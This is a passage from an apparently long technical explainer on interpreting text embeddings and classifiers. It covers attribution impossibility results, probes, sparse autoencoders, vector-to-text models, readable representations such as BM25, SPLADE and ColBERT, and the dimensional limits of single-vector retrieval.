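- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline extends beyond the range that the question is about.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes models that behave in either way near the input and follow simple straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
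- The user sees only the scores.

Suppose the user has to decide between two behaviors, such as "rises" and "falls". Let p₀ be the probability of a correct answer in the worst case when the first is true, and p₁ the same for the second. Then

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare two models:

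- Model 1 is f(x) = x/2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Model 2 rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls back to 1 at x = 2.

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so both scores must be 1 by completeness. But a small increase in x raises the output of model 1 and lowers that of model 2. Completeness ties the score to the change in output from a distant baseline, which doesn't determine how the output changes near the input. With more features, the same construction works for one feature at a time because of linearity.

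Bilodeau and colleagues cite a real example of this mistake. Researchers analyzing cancer trials concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival, but values close to zero don't support that conclusion.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that this problem also arises outside the worst case, in models that nobody trained to fool their users. They prove that a complete and linear score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the curves in a simple family with randomly drawn coefficients. They also trained networks on five tables of data and three image collections, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images.

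None of these experiments used text, and deleting a word is a large change rather than a small one, so the theorem doesn't show that token scores are useless for finding important words. But it does show that a positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the scored feature would raise the output.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions if some features are correlated. It also shows that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem, which is a reason to score a phrase like "not late" as one unit.

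### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For the question of whether the output is sensitive to a feature, they give a test that samples n nearby values and reports sensitivity if any of them changes the output by more than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects real sensitivity with a probability of at least

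1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect sensitivity to one feature 92% of the time. For ten features that vary together, the cost rises to about 20,000 runs.

Questions about the text often take much less work to answer. To find out whether a complaint classifier relies on an email footer, one can delete the footer from 500 messages, embed them again and count how many predictions change. This takes 500 calls to the encoder and requires no attribution method. If nobody has thought of the footer yet, token scores can still help identify it as something to test.

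### A test plan for an embedding classifier

Bastings and colleagues trained the encoder together with the head. With a frozen encoder, one can plant a cue by retraining only the head:

1. Choose an ordinary phrase that has nothing to do with complaints, such as "sent from my tablet". Insert it at random positions in half of the training complaints and in no other messages.
2. Insert a second phrase of the same length in half of the messages of both classes. It doesn't predict anything, so it shows whether a method simply highlights unusual insertions.
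3. Embed the changed messages and train a new head on the vectors. Keep the old head.
4. Add the first phrase to new messages that aren't complaints. Keep those that the new head classifies correctly without the phrase but as complaints with it.
5. Compute token scores for these messages. If the phrase has four tokens, count how many of them are among the four highest scores.
6. Repeat step 5 with the old head, where the phrase should no longer come out on top.

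Using only half of the complaints means the head still has to learn from ordinary words. Step 4 matters most because it selects messages in which the phrase demonstrably changed the prediction. In a message of 100 tokens, random scores would place only 4% of the phrase's tokens in the top four, so a good method should be easy to recognise. Repeating the test with several phrases is better than using one, since a method may find some phrases more easily than others.

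The test is uninformative if the encoder barely represents the phrase. Suppose the toy encoder has a cue word with the vector (1, 1). Adding it to document A gives a sum of (4, 4) over four tokens, so the average is still (1, 1) and no head can detect the word. Similarly, a four-token phrase makes up less than 1% of the average in a 500-token message, and a phrase beyond the cut-off never reaches the encoder. In these cases the head can't learn the cue, so a method that gives the phrase a low score may be right.

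One can check for this before step 3 by training a small classifier to distinguish the vectors of messages containing the phrase from the vectors of the same messages without it. If its accuracy on new messages is little better than 50%, the phrase is unsuitable. Made-up tokens like those of Bastings and colleagues are also a poor choice, because a frozen encoder has never learned a vector for them. Even a detectable phrase may have little influence on the new head. In that case, step 4 leaves very few messages, and a low score still isn't evidence against the method.

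## Explaining a vector by concepts instead of words

Computing or testing token scores requires the document's text and a working encoder. Someone who has only a stored vector can still ask what information it contains, such as whether the message is about money or which language it is in. The answer explains the vector by concepts, and working out those concepts usually requires other documents whose text is known.

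### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of a text from its vector. To find out whether complaint vectors contain information about a message's language, one can label a few hundred archived messages as German or English, train a logistic regression on some of their vectors and test it on the rest. If it does much better than a copy trained on shuffled labels, they do.

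However, the head may not use that information. Suppose that in the toy model, the vectors of billing questions differ from those of other messages by (2, −1) on average. A probe with the weights (2, −1) detects this easily, because its output rises by 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5. The complaint head has the weights (1, 2), so the same difference changes the complaint score by 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0.

For a linear head, multiplying the average difference by the head's weights is a quick test. Comparing the probe's weights with the head's instead is a mistake. If billing questions differed from other messages by (1, 0), the same probe would still detect them and the complaint score would rise by 1, even though the two sets of weights are at right angles. The correct calculation still shows only an association, since the score may differ because billing questions mention delays more often.

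A stronger test is to edit the vector and observe the output, but this can mislead too. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give an example based on work by Makelov and colleagues. A model adds the second and third coordinates of a vector. Text A has the vector (2, 0, 1) and text B has (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. Suppose a researcher believes that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the difference, and copies A's component in that direction into B. B's vector becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, matching A's. The original difference came from the third coordinate, but the edit worked through the second, which is zero for both texts. The matching output therefore seems to confirm a belief that is wrong.

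### Rewriting a vector as sparse features

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder can suggest new ones. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder of its own, and this encoder reads a vector, not a text. For a document vector e, it computes a list of feature activations

z = σ(We + b)

where W and b are learned and σ sets negative values to zero. The list is much longer than e, but almost all its entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

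ê = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each feature has a learned direction dⱼ, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖e − ê‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps the activations sparse, with λ setting the balance. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the largest activations. Training requires only vectors, so a large archive of them is enough even if the text encoder is no longer available.

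The features have no names at first. To name a feature, researchers usually collect texts that activate it and ask a language model what those texts have in common. The name is a guess, which they can test by having a model predict from the name alone which other texts activate the feature.

For a linear head with weights w and constant w₀, the output splits into

g(e) = (w₀ + w·c) + z₁(w·d₁) + … + zₘ(w·dₘ) + w·(e − ê)

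The last term is the remainder, the part of the output that comes from what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Suppose an autoencoder for the toy model has three features and c = (0, 0). For document A, "the late refund", with the vector (1, 1), it gives:

| Part | Activation | Direction | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delay" | 0.9 | (0, 1) | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| "money" | 0.8 | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
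| "courtesy" | 0 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Remainder | | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Sum | | | 3 |

The squared reconstruction error is 0.05, or 2.5% of the vector's squared length, but the remainder makes up 13% of the output. Squaring understates the error, since the remainder is about 16% as long as the vector. A good average reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a good explanation of a particular prediction, and every list of feature contributions should include the remainder.

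Unlike scores for raw coordinates, these contributions don't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes, as long as any rotation of the vectors is also applied to the features' directions. But they still describe only the vector. Document B, "a slow reply", has the same vector, so it also gets 0.8 for "money", although the customer never mentioned money.

The remainder also matters when someone edits a feature. Subtracting "delay" from document A's vector gives (1, 0.1) and an output of 1.2, which is 1.8 lower, matching the table. Rebuilding the vector from the other features gives (0.8, 0) and an output of 0.8, because this also discards the remainder. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the remainder for this reason, but warn that the edited vector may still be unlike that of any real text.

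Captum can compute the contributions for a nonlinear head if the features and the remainder are separate inputs:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    z = sae.encode(e)
    rest = e - sae.decode(z)

def from_features(z, rest):
    return head(sae.decode(z) + rest)

ig = IntegratedGradients(from_features)
feature_scores, rest_scores = ig.attribute((z, rest), target=0)
```

Captum's default baseline is all zeros, so the path starts at the vector c. For a tree ensemble, one can set each active feature to zero in turn and record the change in the prediction.

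### Features of search embeddings

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained autoencoders on the pooled vectors of SimLM, a search encoder. They used about 8.8 million web passages and 0.5 million queries, with 32 features for every coordinate of the vector. The table shows what happened as they allowed more active features per text:

| Average active features | Variation not reconstructed | MRR@10 with reconstructed vectors | Intruders found |
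|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19% | 0.328 | 86% |
| 64 | 15% | 0.347 | 81% |
| 128 | 11% | 0.371 | 76% |

MRR@10 averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the top ten. The original vectors scored 0.411, so discarding the remainder lowered search quality by 10 to 20%. The last column comes from an intrusion test like the one for word vectors. The test gave GPT-4.1 mini the nine passages that activated a feature most strongly and one that didn't activate it, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Using more active features improved the reconstructions but made the features less coherent. The test covers only the strongest activations, so a feature that passes could still activate weakly on unrelated texts.

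Park and colleagues also tested whether the feature names help people. Annotators saw the names and activations of a passage's features and had to find that passage among nine random ones. Across 600 passages, they succeeded 94% of the time. The task is fairly easy, since knowing the general topic would often be enough.

In a harder test, annotators saw a query and two passages with their features, and predicted which passage SimLM ranked higher. The most informative pairs had a correct answer that SimLM ranked below 1,000 and a wrong answer that it ranked higher. Anyone who chose the better answer would have been wrong every time, but annotators predicted the ranking correctly in 92% of cases. The features seem to help people anticipate the encoder's mistakes, though the result would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the accuracy of people who saw only the query and the passages.

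Park and colleagues gave less weight to features that occur in many passages, which made the lists shown to annotators easier to read. As a result, the activations in those lists don't add up to SimLM's similarity score. An explanation of the score itself should use the unweighted contributions.

### Keeping the link to positions in the text

An autoencoder trained on pooled vectors can't show where in the text a concept occurs, but one trained on token vectors can. If the text encoder averages its token vectors and the head is linear, feature j at position i contributes

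zᵢⱼ(w·dⱼ) / n

to the output. Suppose such an autoencoder reconstructs "late" exactly as 4 units of "delay" and "refund" as 2 units of "money", and finds no feature in "the". Then "late" contributes 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 through "delay", "refund" contributes 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 through "money", and the −1/3 from "the" goes into the remainder. These match the token scores from Integrated Gradients, but now each comes with a reason. In a transformer, the features belong to positions whose vectors also contain information from other words.

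Three recent projects use token features, though each builds a new system from them instead of explaining an existing document vector. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, built a search index. They trained autoencoders on the final token vectors of search encoders, with 32,768 features and 16 active per token. For each document, they added up each feature's activations over all tokens, took the square root and treated the result like a word count. They then ranked documents with BM25, a classic formula that rewards documents for containing the query's terms, gives rare terms more weight and corrects for length. The table shows the average NDCG@10 on 15 datasets:

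| Encoder | Usual scoring | BM25 on features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. The gain for Nomic is too small to mean much, particularly since Clavié and colleagues tuned BM25's settings. GTE-ModernColBERT compares token vectors individually, without pooling them, which may be why features didn't help it.

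The difference was much larger on LIMIT, a set of searches designed to be hard for single vectors. Ranking by Contriever's own scores put 2.7% of the relevant documents in the top 20, compared with 51.0% for BM25 on Contriever's features. The token vectors evidently contain a lot of information that a comparison of pooled vectors doesn't use, so a list of matching features can't be taken as an explanation of Contriever's own ranking.

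Clavié and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort the features into types. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", and about a tenth respond to a narrow idea, such as buying or purchasing. Most of the rest respond to a broad topic, such as archaeology. A concept explanation may therefore be only slightly more abstract than a list of words.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use token features to study collections of text. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and keep the highest activation of each of 65,536 features. To compare two collections, they find the features whose frequencies differ most. On collections with known differences in film genre or tone, they scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, with 1 meaning the same and 0.5 meaning related. The average scores were 0.75 and 0.80.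 Comparing collections with a language model alone used two to eight times as many tokens.

They also searched for features that occur together unexpectedly. They hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The combinations showed up in the features. A language model that read the texts directly, in ten different shuffled orders, found the combinations in only some of those orders. In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion.

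The owner of a complaint classifier could use this method to compare messages with high and low scores, even if the classifier's encoder is closed or no longer available, as long as the texts still exist. The result would show how the two groups differ according to Llama, but not which differences affect the classifier's scores. A probe has the same limitation.

### A classifier made only of named features

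A classifier that uses only features avoids the remainder. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built one to detect AI-written text. They took token features from four layers of Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, kept each feature's highest activation in the document and trained a logistic regression on those values. The feature contributions, plus any constant term, add up exactly to the raw score, and an auditor can find the token where each feature was most active.

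Unlike the other projects, this one discards features with unreliable names. Gemini wrote a description of each feature from 10 documents, then used it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 documents. Dugan and colleagues kept only features whose predicted and actual responses had a rank correlation above 0.7.

They then tested whether the contributions predict what happens when the text changes, by having Gemini rewrite 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents from each of two collections to remove one active feature at a time. The rank correlation between a feature's contribution and the resulting change in the score was 0.80 to 0.81 for peer reviews but only 0.41 to 0.62 for a broad mix of texts. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the rewrites also changed features they were meant to leave alone. Even so, on mixed texts a feature's contribution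 is only a rough guide to how the score would change if the author removed that feature.

The features are very specific. One responds to double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. Another responds to the word "seem" in an opinion and counts as evidence of a human author. An auditor who decides that a formatting habit is an unfair reason to accuse someone can remove that feature.

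The descriptions can also help people avoid detection. When Gemini received the active features and rewrote AI texts in three rounds, 60 to 100% of the predictions changed to "human". A simple request to make the text sound more human changed at most 8.7% of predictions, though with only one round of rewriting.

### Unstable features and unreliable names

Different autoencoders can divide the same vector into different features. Suppose the toy autoencoder had learned a feature for late refunds with the direction (1, 1). It could reconstruct document A perfectly with that one feature, which would contribute all 3 points, while "delay" would contribute nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues call it absorption when a specific feature takes over a more general property in this way. A single concept can also split into several features. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that its concept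 is absent.

An autoencoder's settings also affect how well it recovers features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on artificial data with 128 known features. A common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features active at a time, but only 23.4% when it kept 50 active. Nobody knows the true features of a real document vector, so this kind of failure would be hard to notice. One can train several autoencoders from different random starts and trust only the features that recur, but a recurring feature can still have the wrong name.

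Feature names tend to be too broad. Dugan and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, the name will probably leave out the condition, and testing the name won't reveal the mistake. In an informal check, about half their features had nearly perfect names, and the rest had this problem to varying degrees. One name can also fit several unrelated features. A good test should therefore include texts that match the name but shouldn't activate the feature.

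Lamsiyah and colleagues also discuss a study by Heap and colleagues that compared trained language models with randomised ones. In several settings, features from the two kinds of model got similar interpretability scores. A high score may therefore reflect structure in the text and not something the model has learned.

It's also unclear how much features add when the property of interest is already known. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, classifiers built on features seemed to outperform ordinary probes, but the advantage shrank when the probes could also combine information from all tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a well-tuned probe is the right starting point for a known property. Autoencoders make more sense for exploring a collection without knowing what to look for, or when many questions can share one set of features.

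### Describing a vector in sentences

A language model can describe a vector in ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) built such a model for abstracts of clinical trials. A small network converts the document vector into the same form as the language model's token vectors, so it can take the place of a word in a prompt. They trained this network, together with small changes to Llama 3.1 8B, on about 190,000 abstracts and their vectors. The model, ctELM, learned to reconstruct an abstract, write one section or a plain summary, and list what two trials have in common or how they differ.

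Ondov and colleagues embedded the abstracts that ctELM had reconstructed and compared them with the originals. The average cosine similarity was 0.86, versus 0.82 for the best version of vec2text. But ctELM scored only 0.34 out of 1 when a language model judged whether its text described the same trial, even though its fluency score was 0.92. Typical mistakes included replacing a drug with a related one, such as tropisetron with granisetron, and changing 463 patients to 1,000.

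These mistakes are hard to spot because the text is believable. Ondov and colleagues averaged the vectors of pairs of trials and had ctELM write an abstract for each average. Two authors with medical degrees tried to tell these invented abstracts from real ones and were wrong 44% of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Believable text is useful for generating examples, but readers can't assume that a plausible detail in a description came from the vector.

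The language model may fill gaps in its description with what is common in its training data. One could check this by giving it another document's vector and counting how many of its statements still fit the original document. If many do, they are weak evidence of what the original vector contains. A description can't reveal facts about a document that weren't in its text, since the encoder computed the vector from that text. Someone who has the text can learn at most which parts of it the vector preserves, and a missing detail may only mean that the language model failed to extract it from the vector.

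A description covers the whole vector, including parts that have no effect on the head. To find what affects a prediction, one could move the vector in the direction that lowers the head's output and compare the descriptions before and after. Ondov and colleagues did something similar with two probes, one for the sex of a trial's participants and one for their age. They trained each probe on 100 abstracts, half of them synthetic, then moved the vectors of other trials along its direction. With a large enough shift, the participants in the generated abstracts changed between men and women, or between children and older adults, in either direction. The same method should work for a linear complaint head, but the new description could also change in details unrelated to the complaint score. One would therefore have to repeat the comparison for many messages and look for changes that recur.

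## What readable representations cost in accuracy

Probes and sparse features look for readable content in a dense vector that already exists. One can also start with a representation whose parts have a clear meaning, such as a list of word counts. Many people expect this to cost accuracy because they assume that richer representations are less interpretable. That assumption mixes up three properties:

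- how much of the text the representation keeps
- whether its parts have names that people understand
- whether the model's score splits into separate contributions from those parts

A model can have named inputs, a score that is a sum of contributions from each input, or the capacity to distinguish many kinds of document without having all three. Two yes/no answers have clear names but can distinguish only four kinds of document. A random forest on word counts has named inputs, but its score isn't a sum of fixed amounts per word. A linear head on a 768-dimensional dense vector produces a score that splits exactly into 768 contributions, but none of them has a name.

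### Word counts with a linear model

A word-count model has one weight for each word in its vocabulary. Its score is a constant plus the sum of each word's count times its weight. Most versions replace raw counts with TF-IDF values, which give less importance to words that occur in many documents.

The toy complaint classifier is in effect a model of this kind, since its score for a message is the average of the scores its words would get on their own. Replacing the vectors with one weight per word would give the same prediction, and the same word scores as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Using dense vectors therefore doesn't have to prevent a prediction from being traced back to words. In a real encoder, attention makes the words' contributions hard to find.

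Even in the toy model, vectors have an advantage when labels are scarce. Suppose the labelled complaints contain "late" but never "slow". A word-count model then gives "slow" no weight. The toy head can still learn a weight for the second coordinate from those complaints, and that weight gives "slow", whose vector is (0, 3), a score of 6.

### Learned vocabulary weights

SPLADE also uses one entry per vocabulary item but lets a language model set the weights. It builds on BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words and can therefore score every vocabulary item at every position. If zᵢⱼ is the score of item j at position i, the item's weight is

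wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + max(0, zᵢⱼ))

The formula sets negative scores to zero, dampens large ones with a logarithm, and keeps each vocabulary item's highest value across positions. Suppose that in "the late refund" the word "delay" scores 4 at the position of "late" and 1 at "refund". These become log(1 + 4) = 1.61 and log(1 + 1) = 0.69, so "delay" gets a weight of 1.61, and a search for it can find the message although the customer never wrote the word. The similarity of texts x and y is the sum of wⱼ(x) × wⱼ(y) over the vocabulary items they share, so it splits exactly into contributions from those items.

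A reader can see those items and the position that set each weight, but attention mixes information across positions, so the position is only a hint about which words produced the weight. The items' names also need checking, because training rewards good rankings and short lists but doesn't directly test whether the item "delay" always stands for delays. Clavié and colleagues add that SPLADE models need an explicit penalty to keep their lists short and can be sensitive to the tokenizer.

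### Answers to yes/no questions

QAEmb, a method by Benara and colleagues, builds each text's vector from a large language model's answers to a fixed list of yes/no questions. With the questions "Does the message mention a delay?" and "Does it mention money?", document A becomes (1, 1) and document B, "a slow reply", becomes (1, 0). The answers separate these two messages, which the toy encoder merges. A linear head with weights of 2 and 1 would score them 3 and 2.

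Finding out which words made the language model answer "yes" would mean explaining a much larger model, usually by changing the text and asking again.

CQG-MBQA, by Sun and colleagues, also generates its own questions. It clusters word embeddings to find concepts, then looks for questions whose answer is "yes" for related texts and "no" for unrelated ones. A model trained on the answers can then produce the vectors efficiently.

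Opitz and colleagues report that QAEmb beat several baselines at predicting brain responses to language. They also say question-based embeddings don't yet seem to match ordinary encoders, probably because it's hard to find questions that suit every text. Most of the experiments they describe either used weak baselines, such as word counts, or covered a single specialised subject. A team that only sorts complaints has an easier job because it needs only questions relevant to complaints.

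### Vectors divided by aspect

S3BERT, by Opitz and Frank, keeps a dense vector but divides it into sections for aspects of meaning such as negation, number and who did what to whom. During training, a program converts each text into a graph of its meaning and measures how similar two graphs are in each aspect. The encoder learns to produce vectors whose sections are as similar as the graphs are in the corresponding aspects. Training also keeps the overall similarity between two texts close to what the original encoder gave, and a leftover section holds whatever the named aspects miss.

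S3BERT gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score, and the different numbers lower it. This explains the comparison well, but it doesn't help much with a single document. The coordinates within the embedding's negation section aren't individually labelled, so when a classifier relies on that section, a reader can't tell whether it detected a "not".

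### One vector per token

ColBERT skips pooling and keeps a vector for every token. It compares each query token with all the document's tokens, keeps the best match and adds up the results:

s(x, y) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

With document A as the query and the toy encoder's token vectors, the dot products are:

| | a | slow | reply | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| late | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
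| refund | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The score of 21 splits exactly into three matches. Because these vectors come straight from the table, each match is also a match between two words.

Once the encoder uses attention, a match on a word's vector can no longer be reliably traced to that word. Suppose one attention layer replaces the vector at "refund" with the average of the vectors for "late" and "refund", (1, 2). Its dot product with "slow" is now 6 and with "reply" only 3, so ColBERT would match "refund" with "slow". But the half from "late", (0, 2), contributes 2 × 3 = 6, while the half from "refund", (1, 0), contributes nothing. The display would show "refund" as the source of a match that comes entirely from "late".

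Opitz and colleagues give the same warning about all methods that align token vectors. The matches correctly describe how ColBERT added up its score, but attributing that score to words still requires Integrated Gradients or a perturbation method.

### Accuracy on the same searches

Clavié and colleagues also ran SPLADE on BEIR, the collection of 15 search datasets they used to test their sparse features. The table shows NDCG@10 for SPLADE and the other methods. NQ contains factual questions, and Touché contains searches for arguments on controversial topics.

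| Method | Representation | Average | NQ | Touché |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word counts | 0.419 | 0.285 | 0.667 |
| SPLADE-v3 | learned vocabulary weights | 0.502 | 0.586 | 0.293 |
| Contriever | one dense vector | 0.415 | 0.419 | 0.153 |
| Nomic | one dense vector | 0.521 | 0.598 | 0.298 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.316 |

Plain word counts scored about 0.10 lower than Nomic on average, but learned vocabulary weights scored only 0.02 lower. The fairest comparisons are between models from the same period. SPLADE-v3 scored slightly lower than Nomic, while the earlier SPLADE-v2 scored 0.450 to 0.490, depending on its training, which was higher than Contriever. The model with one vector per token scored highest, even though its matches are easier to inspect than a pooled vector.

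Results on individual datasets differ widely from the averages. Word counts scored less than half as high as Nomic on NQ but more than twice as high on Touché. The models also differ in training data and size, and the comparison leaves out the largest current encoders, so readable search may trail the best dense systems by more than it does here.

### Storage and running cost

The storage each representation needs depends largely on its shape. The estimates below are for a document of 200 tokens with 120 different words. They assume 32 bits per number, plus another 32 bits to identify each entry in a sparse list. The 200 SPLADE weights, the 1,000 questions and the 128 numbers per token are only plausible sizes.

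| Representation | Size per document | Work to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 1 KB | counting |
| SPLADE, 200 nonzero weights | 1.6 KB | one encoder pass |
| Answers to 1,000 questions | 0.1 KB | 1,000 answers, or one pass of a trained model |
| Dense vector or S3BERT, 768 numbers | 3 KB | one encoder pass |
| ColBERT, 128 numbers per token | 102 KB | one encoder pass |

ColBERT needs the most storage and computation. A million 200-token documents would take about 102 gigabytes without compression, compared with 3 gigabytes for dense vectors. Comparing a ten-token query with one document takes 2,000 dot products of 128 numbers, or 256,000 multiplications, compared with 768 for a dense vector. Word counts and SPLADE weights can use an inverted index, which lists the documents for each word, so a search only has to score documents that share an entry with the query.

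Question vectors are small but can take a lot of computation to create. If a language model answers each question separately, asking a thousand questions about each of a million documents requires a billion answers, so a large collection practically requires a trained substitute for the language model. For a classifier that reads each message once and stores nothing, the computation needed to create the representation is the only resource that matters.

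### A word-count model that kept up

*What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) found almost no difference in accuracy between a word-count classifier and the best of three convolutional neural networks, which read short runs of word vectors. The task was to assign posts from internet discussion groups to one of 20 topics, with 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 later ones for testing. The word-count classifier, a linear model on TF-IDF values for 70,631 words, got 80.10% of the test posts right. The best network got 80.19%, a difference of about seven posts.

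The explanations differed more. For the topic of medicine, the word-count model gave large scores to "the", "is" and "of" in one post and scored "sickness" as evidence against the topic. For space, its strongest words across the test set included the names "pat" and "henry", which occurred often in training posts on that topic. It could not use "weightlessness", which never appeared in the training data, but the network could use it through its word vector. The network's heat maps also highlighted fewer words, and those words made more sense.

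Arras and colleagues conclude that the network has greater explanatory power. They measure this in three steps:

1. Score the words of each test post for the class that the model predicted.
2. Combine the scores into one summary vector per post. For the network, this means weighting the word vectors by their scores and adding them up.
3. Classify half of the summary vectors by the labels of their nearest neighbours in the other half. Repeat this over ten random splits and report the best average accuracy.

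The network reached 0.8076 and the word-count model 0.7978, a difference significant only at the 0.10 level. The network's result used a separate score for every coordinate of every word vector, and readers do not see these scores. With one score per word, as in a heat map, the same network reached only 0.7847, below the word-count model. The summary vectors also depend on the predicted class, so the test may partly measure how easily one can recover the prediction from them.

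A heat map can look sensible without being more faithful to the model. The odd scores for "the" and "henry" are those words' exact contributions to the word-count model's output, and they revealed faults in that model. The network may have modeled the topics better, but that doesn't make it easier to explain.

### Is the trade-off assumed or measured?

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that people often assume this trade-off without measuring it. When the data are carefully prepared and have meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of previous loans, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

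She gives two reasons to expect this. First, developers who can read a model notice errors in the data, and fixing those errors can make the next version more accurate. Second, if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to understand. She also objects to explaining an opaque model afterwards, because an explanation that doesn't match the model everywhere must be wrong for some inputs.

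The newsgroup results support her. A developer who sees that "henry" counts as evidence that a post is about space can remove people's names from the vocabulary, retrain the model and measure the effect. Accuracy might fall slightly on these test posts if the same people wrote them, but the model would probably work better on posts by other people.

However, words differ somewhat from the features she has in mind. An age of 40 means the same in every record, but "late" means different things in "the late refund" and "the late Mr Smith", and "slow" can express almost the same complaint as "late". The strongest argument for dense encoders therefore comes from tasks that depend on paraphrase or context.

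Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, tested paraphrase directly by replacing the items in 46 short documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3 Embedding, and BM25 then scored below most dense models. The test exaggerates the usual loss because it removes the shared words that BM25 matches. But the large gap on NQ shows that word counts can also work poorly on ordinary questions.

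Readable representations probably reduce accuracy less in classification than in search. A query has only a few words, so a search can miss the right document because of one unmatched synonym. A long message has many words that a classifier might recognize, and the classifier can learn from labelled examples that "slow" and "late" both indicate a complaint. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work in which convolutional networks began to beat word counts only with millions of documents. That work predates encoders that learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text, so it is weak evidence about small datasets today.

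The loss in accuracy also depends on the kind of explanation. Exact pair scores for similarity lowered agreement with human ratings by only 0.3 points, while replacing a search encoder's vectors with sparse features lowered its search quality by 10 to 20%. Any general claim about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability would have to average over these very different cases.

### What a single dense vector can't represent

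Dense vectors have limits of their own. Suppose a search system has n documents and should be able to return any group of k of them, each for some query. Weller and colleagues prove that with vectors of length one and d dimensions, this requires

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups and 2γ is the smallest allowed gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. The proof shows that the query vectors for any two groups must be at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector without any overlap, and all the balls fit inside a larger one of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes limits the number of balls to (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ.

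For a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, embeddings must have at least 425 dimensions to return every possible group of 100 documents, and at least 3,296 to return every group of 1,000. Few users need every group, but a search that combines several conditions can match documents that have little else in common.

To test this in ordinary language, Weller and colleagues created LIMIT, which has 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query has two correct answers, and together the queries cover nearly all pairs of 46 people. Dense models struggled to find even 20% of the answers in their top 100 results. In tests by Clavié and colleagues, BM25 found 94.9% of the answers in its top 20 results, GTE-ModernColBERT found 85.7% and SPLADE-v3 found 66.5%. All three use representations with parts that people can inspect, so on LIMIT the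 readable representations also found most of the answers.

Later work disputes that the number of dimensions is to blame. Even if the system had to return every pair of the 50,000 documents, the bound would require only nine dimensions, and the encoders have hundreds or thousands. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough to return any set of k documents, which is five for pairs. However, that result allows extremely small score gaps. According to a formula in Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, the five-dimensional solution for 50,000 documents guarantees a margin of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹, far too small for ordinary 32-bit numbers.

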